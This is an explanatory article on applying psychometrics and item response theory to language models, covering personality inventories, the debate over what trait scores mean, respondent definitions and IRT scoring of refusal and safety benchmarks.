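# Latent-trait measurement of language model dispositions

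## Latent traits and why researchers look for them in language models

Psychometrics is the branch of psychology that uses people's answers to test questions to measure attributes nobody can observe directly, such as anxiety or reasoning ability. Since about 2022, researchers have applied its methods to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They want to measure how a model tends to behave, such as how readily it takes risks or how often it gives in to a user who is wrong, and to compare the results across models.

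In a typical test, a tester shows a model the sentence "I worry about things" and asks it to rate how well the sentence describes it, from 1 (very inaccurate) to 5 (very accurate). The model answers 4. The tester repeats this with "I keep my cool" and a few dozen more sentences, averages the ratings, and reports that the model has a neuroticism score of 3.4. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026) gave 56 models a 300-item test of this kind in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*.

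Each sentence in such a test is an *item*, a general term for any question, prompt or task whose response is scored. The numbers one to five form a *rating scale*, and a questionnaire that uses a rating scale with self-descriptive statements is an *inventory*. An item's *keying* is the direction in which agreement affects the trait score. "I worry about things" is forward-keyed for neuroticism because agreeing with it indicates more of the trait. "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed, since agreement indicates less neuroticism, so the tester flips its rating by subtracting it from 6. A model that rates the first sentence 4 and the second 2 gets item scores of 4 and 6 − 2 = 4, for a mean of 4.

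Neuroticism (anxious, touchy) is one of the *Big Five*, the most widely used description of human personality. The other four traits are openness (curious, imaginative), conscientiousness (organized, thorough), extraversion (talkative, assertive) and agreeableness (kind, forgiving). *FATE-5* (2026), a paper on steering these traits in models, lists the standard inventories: the Big Five Inventory, the NEO Five-Factor Inventory and the public-domain IPIP-NEO-120. Meyer and colleagues used a longer test related to the IPIP-NEO-120.

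Adding up the ratings mainly assumes that they have something in common. A *latent trait*, written θ, is an unobserved quantity that a tester infers from answers to many items and that should explain those answers. *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), a review of the field, describes psychometrics as leaning towards a causal view of measurement, in which the trait causes the answers. On this view, someone worries, loses their temper and regrets things later because they are high in neuroticism. If the answers have no such common cause in the respondent (the person or model taking the test), the ratings can still be added up, but the sum does not measure a trait.

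An early result shows how a personality inventory can give a misleading score for a language model. In *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*, Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) assembled a Machine Personality Inventory from existing human items and gave the 120-item form to six models. BART, an older model with no training in following instructions, scored 3.83 on neuroticism, against a human average of 2.80. Its item scores had a standard deviation of 1.82, the largest possible for a mean of 3.83 on a five-point scale. With 24 items per trait, only 17 fives and 7 ones would produce these figures. BART's scores on the other four traits are also consistent with a mixture of only ones and fives. A respondent who picked the same end of the scale for every statement would produce this pattern, because the keying would turn some picks into fives and the rest into ones.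 If BART did this, its 3.83 reflects how many items are keyed in each direction, not its temperament. Jiang and colleagues did treat a large spread as a sign that a model lacks a stable personality.

### The true-score equation

Classical test theory, the oldest formal account of test scores, starts from one equation:

$$X = T + E$$

Here X is the observed score, T the true score and E the error. The theory defines T as the average score the respondent would get over endless independent repetitions of the same test, so E averages to zero. Suppose five runs of an inventory give a model 3.4, 3.1, 3.3, 3.6 and 3.1. The best estimate of T is their mean, 3.3, and the estimated errors are +0.1, −0.2, 0, +0.3 and −0.2.

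The endless repetitions are a thought experiment for people, who remember the questions, but a tester can come close to carrying them out with a language model by asking again in a fresh conversation each time. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, gave each model each of 300 items 30 times in this way.

Despite its name, the true score T includes everything that recurs from one repetition to the next, so it can reflect a habit of choosing high numbers or a quirk of the prompt's wording as well as the trait. Jiang and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a model always produces its most probable answer. Repetition at that setting leaves no error, so BART's 3.83 would come back every time and count as its true score. Meyer and colleagues therefore write a response as the sum of a trait part, a response-bias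 part and noise, and use the contrast between forward- and reverse-keyed items to separate the trait from the bias.

### Capability and disposition

*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) informally distinguishes a capability, which is what a system can do, from a propensity, which is what it tends to do. A neuroticism score measures a propensity, unlike a score on a mathematics test, which measures a capability. In personality-like measurement, a *disposition* is a propensity to behave in a certain way across situations.

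A model's dispositions can make it perform a task worse than its capabilities allow. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a system that is excellent at assigning staff to jobs but has a gender or age bias. It will produce poor assignments although it can produce optimal ones, and a test of its planning ability would not reveal why. In the paper's reverse example, a fluent communicator may do badly at persuasion because it has little tendency to manipulate. More capability is generally better, but a model can have too little or too much of a disposition such as caution.

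A more exact version comes from Voudouris, Thalmann and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What AI Systems Might Do*. They begin with fragility. A wine glass is fragile even while it sits safely on a shelf, because it would break if something struck it hard enough. To measure fragility one varies the force and watches for the break. For an AI system they write the same idea as a conditional probability,

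$$p(v \mid \pi, \theta)$$

where v is the behaviour, π the relevant features of the situation and θ the properties of the system. Measuring a capability means varying the *demands* in π, such as the number of digits in a sum. Measuring a propensity means varying the *incentives*: whether the prompt presents a harmful act as justified, say, or whether anything in the context hints that someone is monitoring. (Voudouris and colleagues use "disposition" for both kinds and keep "propensity" for the second, so their propensity is a disposition in the narrower sense.) The inventory case looks odd beside this formula. "I worry about things" varies no incentive, and the tester never sees the model in a situation where worrying would make a difference.

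*Self-report items* require respondents to describe themselves, while *behavioural items* put them in a situation and score what they do. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give an example that reveals a tendency towards risk-taking without asking about it: a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The expected values are $10, $15 and $5, so a respondent who takes the certain $10 gives up $5 in expected value to avoid risk, and one who takes the 1% chance gives up $10 to seek it.

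*Do GPT Language Models Suffer From Split Personality Disorder?* (2024) states that traits like personality and values, unlike abilities, can usually be measured directly only through introspection. This seems too strong even for people, since psychologists have long observed how they behave in lottery tasks and economic games. Introspection is an even weaker basis for measuring traits in models. A person rating the statement "I worry about things" can draw on a lifetime of memories, whereas a model in a new conversation has no record of earlier ones and can draw only on the effects of its training. Whether its self-description matches its behavior is an empirical question.

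### Why a scale, and not just a rate

Researchers can measure a disposition without a latent-trait model by counting how often it appears. To measure sycophancy (the tendency to tell users what they want to hear), for example, they can give a model a thousand prompts in which the user is wrong and report how often it agrees. Many evaluations do this. The case for a more elaborate method is clearest when researchers want to know how a tendency changes as models grow, and it starts from the one quantity whose growth they can already forecast.

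That quantity is training loss, roughly the penalty a model incurs for assigning low probability to the word that actually comes next. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes the best-known formula, the Chinchilla law, which has three terms:

$$L(N, D) = L_0 + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the amount of training text, and L₀ is a floor that the loss cannot go below, however much computing power is used. Researchers fit the remaining constants on small models. If α were 0.3, ten times as many parameters would multiply the second term by 10 to the power −0.3, or about one half. A contribution of 0.40 at one billion parameters would fall to 0.20 at ten billion and 0.10 at a hundred billion. Developers can therefore estimate the loss of a very large model before they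 pay to train it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the relationship between scale and performance has held over six orders of magnitude of model size.

The same report cautions that scaling laws are empirical regularities that may not hold beyond the range of past experience, and that they describe technical metrics rather than usefulness. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) adds that researchers often cannot predict particular capabilities even where they can predict loss. Researchers can still plot a loss curve across model sizes, partly because loss is the same quantity at every size. They can score a model with one billion parameters and a model with a hundred billion on the same held-out text, in the same units.

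A hypothetical attempt to draw the curve for sycophancy might use two benchmarks that mix two kinds of prompts in different proportions. In one kind, the user mildly hints at the wrong answer, and in the other, the user insists on it.

| | Gives in to a hint | Gives in to insistence | Benchmark A (80% hints) | Benchmark B (20% hints) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small model | 10% | 60% | 20% | 50% |
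| Large model | 20% | 40% | 24% | 36% |

Sycophancy can rise with model size on one benchmark and fall on another, even if neither benchmark contains a mistake. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues raise this problem with existing tests of propensities, which reduce behaviour to one figure that depends on the mixture of situations. Voudouris and colleagues compare this to measuring the temperature of a cup of tea by dipping in eight makeshift indicators, among them a piece of chocolate and somebody's hand, and counting how many react. If five do, the tea has a temperature of 62.5%. The figure rises with heat, but another set of indicators would give another figure for the same tea.

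A latent-trait model tries to separate the effect of the prompts from the disposition of the language model. It estimates a position for each item and a θ for each respondent on the same scale, which allows comparisons between respondents who answered different items. Item response theory is the standard way of doing this. If the two benchmarks differed only in how hard their prompts push, each model's θ would be the same on both, apart from error. In the invented figures, however, the small model gives in less to hints and more to insistence than the other model does, so no single ordering of the two is correct, and a single θ would hide this difference. A latent trait therefore removes the score's dependence on the mixture of prompts only where one number is enough to describe the tendency.

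Questionnaire items may also correlate differently in small models than in large ones. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which models answered questionnaires under assigned personas, and compares the correlations between subscales with those found in people. The correlations were weaker than the human ones in the smaller models and stronger in the larger models. A curve of trait scores against model size would then measure different things at different sizes, whereas a loss curve measures the same quantity throughout.

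### From single inventories to a field

Researchers have long given machines psychological tests, but for decades these were tests of ability. Ye and colleagues trace the practice to a 1964 program that solved parts of intelligence tests, and to the "psychometric AI" of the early 2000s, which aimed to build systems that would excel on every established test of mental ability. Researchers could not give machines inventories until systems could respond to any sentence.

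Like the study by Jiang and colleagues, *Who is GPT-3?* appeared in 2022. Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg (2022) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 the 60-item HEXACO inventory, which adds honesty-humility to five traits close to the Big Five. They collected 100 answers per item at each of ten temperatures above zero, and one per item at temperature zero. The scores resembled those of human samples, but most shifted with temperature. Agreeableness, for example, rose from 3.10 at zero to 3.28 at the highest temperature. Some correlations between traits matched human data and others did not, with no consistent pattern.

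Both studies reached favorable conclusions, but Jiang and colleagues claimed more than their data support. They credit GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small instruction-trained model, with human-level consistency on all five traits. The data support this for Alpaca but not for GPT-3.5, whose item scores on neuroticism had a spread of 1.69, compared with 1.03 for people and 1.58 for GPT-Neo, one of the models they describe as lacking a stable personality.

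For *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, published at the end of 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues at Anthropic had a language model write the test items. This made it easy to test for behaviours that no inventory written for humans covers, and to compare answers across model sizes. They found that larger models more often repeated a user's opinion back.

A year later, in *AI Psychometrics*, Pellert, Lechner and colleagues made the theoretical case for using human tests on models. They argue that training text carries traces of its many authors' personalities and values, and that models acquire traits from it, "metaphorically speaking". Ye and colleagues then named the field LLM psychometrics. They use "construct" to mean a systematic pattern in a model's responses, and make no claim about an inner state behind it. Some later work claims even less. *Measuring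 Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling* (2026), for example, uses seven human scales as probes to elicit responses, but does not combine them into a personality score. In October 2026, Romero and colleagues released items for 28 propensities, from risk aversion to need for power. One reason they give for measuring propensities is that the European Union's code of practice for AI suggests considering them.

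Although the literature has grown, researchers still disagree about what the scores measure. Ye and colleagues report that recent models score high on openness and agreeableness and low on neuroticism, which they attribute to training that favours safe and helpful answers. Meyer and colleagues, who studied a largely different set of models, conclude that such profiles are mostly artifacts of the questionnaire. To decide between these interpretations, researchers have to test a model's score as psychometricians test any other score. They need to check whether it would recur with other runs, wordings and items, and whether it reflects the trait it is named after or something else that is equally stable. They also need to check whether a 3.4 means the same thing for a small model as for a large one, and whether the score predicts anything the model does outside the test.

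A good answer to one of these questions does not guarantee a good answer to the next. Contreras wrote items about the habits of chatbots, such as refusing too much or adding disclaimers, and tested 25 models up to about the generation of Claude Opus 4.6. The scores were highly repeatable but mostly had little relation to the behaviour human raters saw in the same models. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026) reports a more mixed result. Models with higher average neuroticism scores took less risk in a card game, but changes in a model's score between conditions were not matched by changes in its behaviour.

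## What a trait score claims about a model, and who counts as the respondent

A tester who reports that a model has a caution level of 1.2 could mean three things. The score could measure a property of the model that causes its answers. It could be just a summary of those answers. Or it could describe what the model would do as situations become riskier, including situations it has not been tested in. These claims need different evidence, and some of the dispute over personality tests for language models arises because critics attack one claim while defenders argue for another.

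### Three readings of a trait score

On the causal reading, the trait produces the answers. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, use a model of this form for a single item:

$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\theta + \varepsilon_i$$

Here Xᵢ is the score on item i, αᵢ is the item's baseline, and εᵢ is noise. The *loading* λᵢ is how much the score changes when the trait rises by one unit. With a baseline of 3 and a loading of 0.6, a respondent at θ = 1 should score about 3.6 and one at θ = −1 about 2.4. Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argued in *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (2003) that such models make sense only if the trait is real. Sühr and colleagues use a similarly strict definition of validity, under which a test measures an attribute only if the attribute exists and variation in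 it causes variation in the scores.

Evidence of this kind comes slowly. Psychologists began to propose in 1974 that people have a working memory separate from short-term memory, and they needed decades of experiments to make the case. Researchers who study language models have the advantage of being able to change a model's weights, training data or context and measure how its answers change. If a change raises θ by 1, the score on an item with a loading of 0.6 should rise by 0.6, and the score on a reverse-keyed item with a loading of −0.5 should fall by 0.5. If the reverse-keyed item's score rises too, the change has affected something other than the trait.

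On the summary reading, the answers make up the score, much as prices make up a price index. The score doesn't have to correspond to anything inside the model. It only has to be repeatable and useful for some purpose, such as ranking. Voudouris and colleagues argue that item response theory, as AI evaluators mostly use it, produces only this kind of score. The evaluators estimate θ and item difficulty together from one table of successes and failures. An item then counts as difficult because many models failed it, and two equally difficult items may call on different skills.

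Voudouris and colleagues also object that the estimates shift when stronger or weaker models join the sample, although a model's disposition cannot depend on which other models somebody tested. Part of this shift comes only from where the zero lies. Suppose two models sit at −0.5 and 0.5 on a scale whose zero is the sample average. A third model at 3 moves the average to 1, which puts the first two at −1.5 and −0.5, but the gap between them is still 1. The objection matters when the statistical model fits the answers badly, because new respondents can then change the gaps as well. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues favour rubrics, which place an item on the scale without using any model's results on it.

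The dispositional reading concerns how behaviour changes with the situation. In this invented example, two models receive requests at four levels of risk:

| | Risk 1 | Risk 2 | Risk 3 | Risk 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A refuses | 5% | 25% | 75% | 95% | 50% |
| Model B refuses | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A and B have the same summary score for caution. On the dispositional reading, though, only A is cautious about risk, because its answers change between risk levels 2 and 3, while B's answers stay the same as the risk rises.

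To support a dispositional claim, a tester has to hold the model fixed, choose the features of the situation that ought to matter, define their levels before testing and then vary them. Voudouris and colleagues require evidence that these features cause the behaviour to change, but not an explanation of how the network produces the change. They admit that no mature theory says which features matter for AI systems. It is also easy to choose the wrong behaviour to count. They introduce their own illustration as a propensity to give honest answers under pressure, but they propose to count disallowed advice, which a perfectly honest system might give. A curve drawn over the wrong features, or for the wrong behaviour, summarises the test results in more detail but doesn't support the dispositional claim.

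### The argument that human trait scores are an ontological error

Sühr and colleagues compare a personality test given to a language model with a heart-rate monitor strapped to a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but the robot has no pulse. Their argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Psychologists calibrate a test on a particular population. They choose its items for, and estimate its loadings from, a group such as English-speaking adults aged 18 to 89.
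2. A score gives a respondent's trait level only if the items relate to the trait for that respondent as they did in that population.
3. Language models do not belong to that population, and the traits themselves are abstractions from human behaviour, which bodies and social life have shaped.
4. Nobody has shown that the relation between items and traits carries over to models, and the checks so far suggest that it does not.
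5. Reading a model's score as its level of the human trait is therefore an error.

They add that human-looking averages are not evidence to the contrary. In one reference sample, average human scores ran from 2.89 to 3.66 on a five-point scale, and a respondent can also score in that range by giving the same answer to both forward- and reverse-keyed items.

For premise 4, Sühr and colleagues give the example of the item "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things". Its loading on open-mindedness was 0.60 among 470 people, but 0.25 when they gave the same 60-item inventory to GPT-4 a hundred times. The squared loading is the share of the item's variance associated with the trait, which is 36% for people and about 6% for GPT-4. Another 18 items dropped out of the analysis because GPT-4 never varied its answer to them.

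This comparison is weaker than it looks because the 0.60 is based on differences among 470 people, and the 0.25 on differences among a hundred repetitions by one system. The matching human figure would come from asking one person a hundred times. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable. They add that the inventory also worked differently for models in their earlier experiments with assigned personas.

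Premises 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. Premise 3 shows only that the loadings may not carry over, and Sühr and colleagues themselves write that nobody can prove that models lack personality. The robot arm example makes the case seem stronger than it is, since everyone already knows that a robot has no pulse. The argument establishes that the inference from score to human trait lacks support, but it does not settle what kind of thing a model is. The lack of support is still a serious problem, because without it a tester is not justified in telling readers that a model is more neurotic than the average person.

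The objection does not affect the dispositional reading, because saying that a model "refuses more often as the risk rises" attributes no human trait or inner personality to it. *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) similarly treats artificial agents as "psychometric subjects" without assuming that they are "psychological subjects". Sühr and colleagues also want tests built for AI systems. But a tester who stops claiming to measure the human trait can no longer rely on the decades of human evidence behind the test, and has to validate the score from scratch.

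### Six characteristics of personality

In *LLMs Aren't Human*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) start from the concept of personality rather than test calibration. They take six characteristics of personality traits from the psychological literature and ask whether models' answers to Big Five tests show them. They conclude that models do not fully show any of the six, and therefore that the tests do not measure an equivalent of human personality.

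| A personality trait is... | Evidence for models | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| internal to the individual | Answers to related items agree acceptably in some studies | Scores vary with the test format and may only reflect word probabilities |
| stable over time | Some repeated tests gave similar scores | One study found limited stability; retest coefficients are missing elsewhere |
| consistent across situations | Little beyond the idea that a fixed network could have a core pattern | Scores shift with prompts, personas and conversation partners |
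| different between individuals | Some studies report distinct profiles | Most find the same socially desirable profile |
| a cause of behaviour | Prompted traits change essays, posts and risk-taking | Self-reports do not consistently predict honesty or sycophancy |
| a good description of the individual | None | Items such as "I am the life of the party" do not apply |

"Fully" sets a high standard that people may not meet. *Personas Are Not People* (2026) cites a study of Reddit users in which 72 to 74% of the variance in trait-related behaviour was within persons rather than between them, although this figure includes measurement noise. Personality psychologists have responded to such variation by describing a trait as a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. A model whose scores vary with the prompt could have a trait in this sense, provided their distribution has a stable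 centre.

The movement might still differ from the human kind. The same paper reports that models under personas do not track changes in context. In one test, *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) compares replies written for different psychological profiles with replies written for no profile. The distance from the no-profile replies did not differ significantly between profiles (p = 0.054), which the paper takes as a sign that models respond to having a persona but hardly distinguish one from another. This evidence is weak because the result only just misses the usual threshold of 0.05, and two replies can be equally far from a third while having little in common.

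The shared profile is a problem for ranking models, but less so for describing a single model, since a glass is fragile even if every other glass is equally fragile. However, if the profile is mostly an artifact of the questionnaire, as Meyer and colleagues conclude, it is not evidence about traits for either purpose. Much of the evidence against consistency comes from studies that told a model to adopt a personality and found that it did. Whether that counts as inconsistency depends on whether the model with the persona is the same respondent as the model without it.

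Zierahn and colleagues leave open the possibility that models have stable characteristics of their own, and suggest that one may be how strictly a model follows instructions. So their conclusion, too, is about human personality. Someone who instead claims that a model has a disposition still needs evidence of stability and has to say what remains stable.

### Who counts as one respondent

In human testing a respondent is a person, but Sühr and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what counts as a respondent when the test is given to a language model. Some researchers have counted a model at its default settings as one respondent, while others have counted a model under a persona prompt or a single run.

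The choice of respondent can determine the result before the test begins. Suppose scores on a risk-taking test have a variance of 0.01 across repeated runs. Two models score 3.0 and 3.4 at their default settings. The first scores 2 under a timid persona, 3 under a neutral one and 4 under a daring one.

| Respondents | Variance between respondents | Variance between runs | Share due to respondents |
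|---|---|---|---|
| Two models at default settings | 0.04 | 0.01 | 80% |
| One model under three personas | 0.67 | 0.01 | 99% |
| Repeated runs of one model | 0 | 0.01 | 0% |

The last column is a simple form of reliability, the share of the variation in scores that would recur. Every row uses the same items. The 99% comes from the instructions, and the tester could raise it by writing more extreme personas.

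### Samples of personas

*Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) has the most elaborate persona sample. It uses a *situational judgment test*, which describes a realistic situation and asks the respondent to choose a course of action. Experts wrote 20 scenarios about police work, and a language model expanded them into a large bank. Each scenario has six options, one for each HEXACO trait. In one scenario, an officer arrives alone at a closed shop whose door has been forced. The option for conscientiousness is to secure the perimeter and follow procedure, and the option for openness is to try something inventive, such as turning the patrol car to light up the entrance.

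Yost and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 write police personas, each from demographic details, the summary of a police memoir and one of eight archetypes such as the "Tough Cop". For the main results Gemma-3-4b, a small open model, answered as each persona. They then fitted a *multidimensional* item response model, meaning one with several traits at once. It gives the probability that persona p picks option k in scenario j:

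$$P(Y_{pj}=k)=\frac{\exp(\alpha_{jk}+a_j\,\theta_{pk})}{\sum_{m=1}^{6}\exp(\alpha_{jm}+a_j\,\theta_{pm})}$$

The term αⱼₖ is the general appeal of the option, θₚₖ is the persona's level on the option's trait, and aⱼ is the scenario's discrimination. If all six options have the same appeal, a persona at zero on every trait picks the agreeable one with probability 1/6, or 17%. Raising the persona's agreeableness to 1 increases that probability to 50% in a scenario with a discrimination of 1.6, about the average in the study, and to 25% in one with a discrimination of 0.5.

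The fit covered 250 personas and 150 scenarios, keeping the most common of five answers to each scenario. About three quarters of the scenarios had a discrimination above 1. The personas' trait scores were consistent across runs, with reliability coefficients of at least 0.87. Yost and colleagues describe the result as recovering latent HEXACO traits, but add that they do not mean human personality.

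"Recovery" promises too much. The formula assigns every option to one trait in advance, so the analysis could not have turned up four dimensions, or six different ones. The evidence that the traits predict choices is partly circular, because the fitted traits come from those same choices. (Five of the six predict them significantly according to the appendix, and four according to the main text.)

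Yost and colleagues also report that differences between personas account for only 3.75% of the variance in responses, against 38.9% for scenarios. The persona figure probably has no clear meaning, and so doesn't show that the instructions hardly matter. They number the six options from 0 to 5 in the alphabetical order of the traits. Given the option shares they report, these codes would have a variance of 2.37, very close to the total of 2.40 in their breakdown, which suggests that the breakdown treats the codes as quantities. If it does, listing the traits in another order would change the percentages.

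The results by archetype are easier to interpret. Personas built on the "Reciprocator", a friendly and cooperative officer, chose agreeable options about two standard deviations more often than Gemma did without a persona. The lazy officer scored more than five standard deviations below Gemma without a persona on honesty-humility. Gemma followed its instructions, so the trait scores describe the characters it can play. The study has only one respondent for Gemma at its default settings, which is too few to analyze differences between respondents.

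Personas can also produce stable differences that don't reflect the people they stand for. In *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), 31 models answered survey questions as 30 real people whose own answers were on record, 20 times for each person. On an item about attitudes to change, the 20 answers for a given person were nearly identical, but their average correlated only 0.05 with the person's own answer. It correlated −0.72 with a single persona field, how relevant the changes were to the person, because the models had turned that field into the answer.

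The persona is also not always the strongest influence in the prompt. In *The Unsampled Truth*, Schwager, Hau and colleagues (2026) gave two inventories to 13 open models of up to 14 billion parameters, combining five personas with rewordings of the prompt that kept its meaning. For a substantial share of the items, the rewordings accounted for more of the explained variation than the personas did. At least in small models, two "respondents" may therefore differ mainly because one prompt labelled the answer options with letters and the other used numbers.

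### Samples of models at their default settings

Testing each model without a persona avoids variance created by the instructions, but leaves few respondents. Contreras collected 258,000 answers from only 25 models. Repeated runs make each model's score more precise but don't add respondents. With 25 independent respondents, an observed correlation of 0.4 between two traits has a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.69.

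Models are not independent either. Those from one developer share training data and methods, and sometimes weights. Sühr and colleagues count about 4,500 models on one public leaderboard, many of which derive from very few pretrained models. Survey statisticians have a rough correction for such clusters,

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

where n is the number of respondents, m the number in each family and ρ the correlation between members of a family. If 25 models came from five families of five with ρ = 0.5, they would be worth 25/3, or about eight, independent respondents. The interval around the correlation of 0.4 would then run from about −0.42 to 0.86, which says almost nothing.

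### Differences between respondents and changes within one

Even with a large sample of independent models, a factor analysis across models describes how models differ from each other, and a single model need not vary along the same dimensions.

In the standard human example, recounted in *Nonergodicity and Simpson's paradox in neurocognitive dynamics of cognitive control*, faster people are often also more accurate, but any one person who tries to go faster makes more mistakes. The same can happen with traits. *Person, Population, Mechanism. Three Main Branches of Psychological Science* describes an analysis in which fear and avoidance were positively correlated across people in all six samples, but the correlation within individuals varied widely and was negative for a few.

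A model could easily show such a reversal. Suppose model A hedges in 20% of its answers and refuses 10% of requests, while model B hedges in 40% and refuses 30%. Across models, hedging and refusing go together, and a factor analyst might call the common factor caution. B's developer then instructs it to refuse less. Refusals fall to 10% and hedging rises to 60%, because B now answers the requests it used to refuse, but adds warnings. Within B the two behaviours trade off, so it would be wrong to predict from the correlation across models that hedging would fall too.

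Borsboom and colleagues accept this limit even on the causal reading. They hold that differences in a trait may cause differences in scores between people, although the trait does not act as a cause within any one person. Weinberger objected that if a latent variable is a cause, it must act within individuals. *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), a reply, acknowledges that this objection makes clear how strong the assumptions behind such models are. For language models the question is partly practical, since researchers can intervene on a single model and see which answers change. Until they do, they cannot use a factor found across models to predict what retraining one of them would change.

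### One set of weights under two system prompts

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before every conversation. Suppose a company offers model M as a bank's assistant, with a system prompt that instructs it to be careful, and as a brainstorming tool, with a system prompt that instructs it to be bold. M takes the risky option in 20% of test situations as the bank's assistant and in 60% as the brainstorming tool.

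If the respondent is the set of weights, the system prompt is part of the situation, and the 40-point gap shows how M reacts to instructions. By the criteria of Zierahn and colleagues, this inconsistency across situations is evidence against a trait. If the respondent is the deployed system, the gap is a difference between two respondents with different trait levels, which the same criteria count as evidence for a trait.

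Voudouris and colleagues hold that no choice of subject is correct for every purpose, but that the tester must state which one was chosen. They compare a deployed model to a fragile glass in a protective box, where one can measure the glass alone or the glass and box together. The bank's customers cannot remove the system prompt, so the bank should test the model and prompt together. A researcher who wants to follow a disposition from one model version to the next needs to treat the weights as the respondent and test every version with the same set of system prompts.

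Whether a set of weights has one trait level is then something to test. Two more invented models show how:

| Takes the risky option | Bank prompt | Brainstorming prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Model M | 20% | 60% |
| Model N | 30% | 70% |
| Model O | 30% | 40% |

N takes more risks than M under both prompts, so a tester can call N more risk-taking without naming a prompt. O takes more risks than M under the bank prompt but fewer under the brainstorming prompt, so the tester has to name a prompt to say which of the two is more risk-taking. Treating each deployed system (a model with its prompt) as a separate respondent avoids this conflict, but it does not double the evidence, because the two versions of M share all their weights. Counting them as independent would repeat the problem of model families in its most extreme form.

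## Item response theory: how a trait and an item produce an answer

Item response theory (IRT) is a way to separate a model's disposition from the tester's choice of situations. It gives each respondent a trait level, θ, and each item a few numbers, and computes the probability of an answer from both. Educational testers commonly use IRT to score exams, so the terms "ability" and "correct" answer appear in its literature even where neither fits. For a disposition, θ is the strength of the tendency, and the "correct" answer is the one that counts towards it. If the disposition is caution, that could be refusing a harmful request.

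### The two-parameter model

Perrett and Kanopka (2026), in *Measurement Induced Confounding*, set out a widely used version, the two-parameter logistic model:

$$P = \sigma\big(a(\theta - b)\big) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-b)}}$$

The model is P = σ(a(θ − b)), where P is the probability that the respondent gives the answer that counts towards the trait, and θ is the respondent's trait level. The item's *difficulty* b is the trait level at which P is one half, and its *discrimination* a is how steeply P rises around that level. The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. P depends on θ and b only through their difference, so respondents and items have positions on the same scale.

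Suppose a harmful request has a = 1.5 and b = 0. For a model at θ = −1, a(θ − b) is −1.5, and σ(−1.5) is 0.18, so the model refuses with a probability of 18%. At θ = 1 the probability is 82%. Two other requests show what happens when the discrimination is lower or the difficulty higher:

| Probability of refusing | θ = −1 | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 1.5, b = 0 | 18% | 50% | 82% |
| a = 0.5, b = 0 | 38% | 50% | 62% |
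| a = 1.5, b = 2 | 1% | 5% | 18% |

A request with a difficulty of 2 is one that only very cautious models usually refuse, perhaps because a long story disguises the harm.

To score a model, a tester finds the θ that makes the model's answers most likely. Answers to items with high discrimination carry more weight. Suppose a test consists of the first two requests in the table. Model A refuses only the one with a = 1.5, and model B refuses only the one with a = 0.5. Each refuses one of the two requests, but the estimate of θ is about 0.9 for A and −0.9 for B.

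The same thing happens in real data. Takayama and Shimizu (2026), in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models*, fitted this formula to MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of knowledge. On questions about high school government and politics, models with similar average scores had different values of θ, and models derived from Mistral, an open model, mostly formed a separate band. The weighting improves on a plain average only if the estimated discriminations are accurate.

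### How much one answer reveals

*Item information* measures how precisely an answer locates a respondent:

$$I(\theta) = a^2 P(1-P)$$

At θ = 0, the request with a = 1.5 and b = 0 provides information of 2.25 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.56. The request with a = 0.5 provides 0.06, one ninth as much, because its discrimination is one third as large and information depends on the square of discrimination. Information adds up across independent items, and the standard error of θ is roughly one divided by the square root of the total. Sixteen requests with a = 1.5 give a total of 9 and a standard error of 0.33. With a = 0.5, the same precision requires 144 requests.

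Information also falls as a respondent's θ moves away from the item's difficulty. At θ = 3, a model is nearly certain to refuse the request with a = 1.5, so that request's information drops to 0.02, below the other request's 0.04. A benchmark made of requests that almost every model refuses therefore provides little information about how those models differ, even if it is long. Such benchmarks are common in safety testing. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, examined four datasets from Stanford's HELM Safety leaderboard that plausibly measure whether models refuse harmful requests. On three of them, the average pass rate was between 92% and 94%.

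IRT cannot restore the missing information, although its scores can give that impression. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, fitted the two-parameter model to six safety benchmarks. On Anthropic Red Team, which has 1,000 items, 67 of 77 models gave safe answers more than 95% of the time, yet their θ ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Spagliardi and colleagues regard this as finer resolution among the safest models. They give the example of two models with safety scores of 0.957 and 0.999 (43 unsafe answers and one), which can be nearly five units apart on θ. The raw scores already showed this difference, and the logistic scale, which has no upper limit, stretched it. At the top of that range, a single answer can change a model's θ substantially.

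### Simpler and richer versions

The *one-parameter* or *Rasch* model gives every item the same discrimination, so models that answered the same items rank by how many they passed. The three-parameter model adds a floor for lucky guesses, and the four-parameter model also adds a ceiling for careless mistakes.

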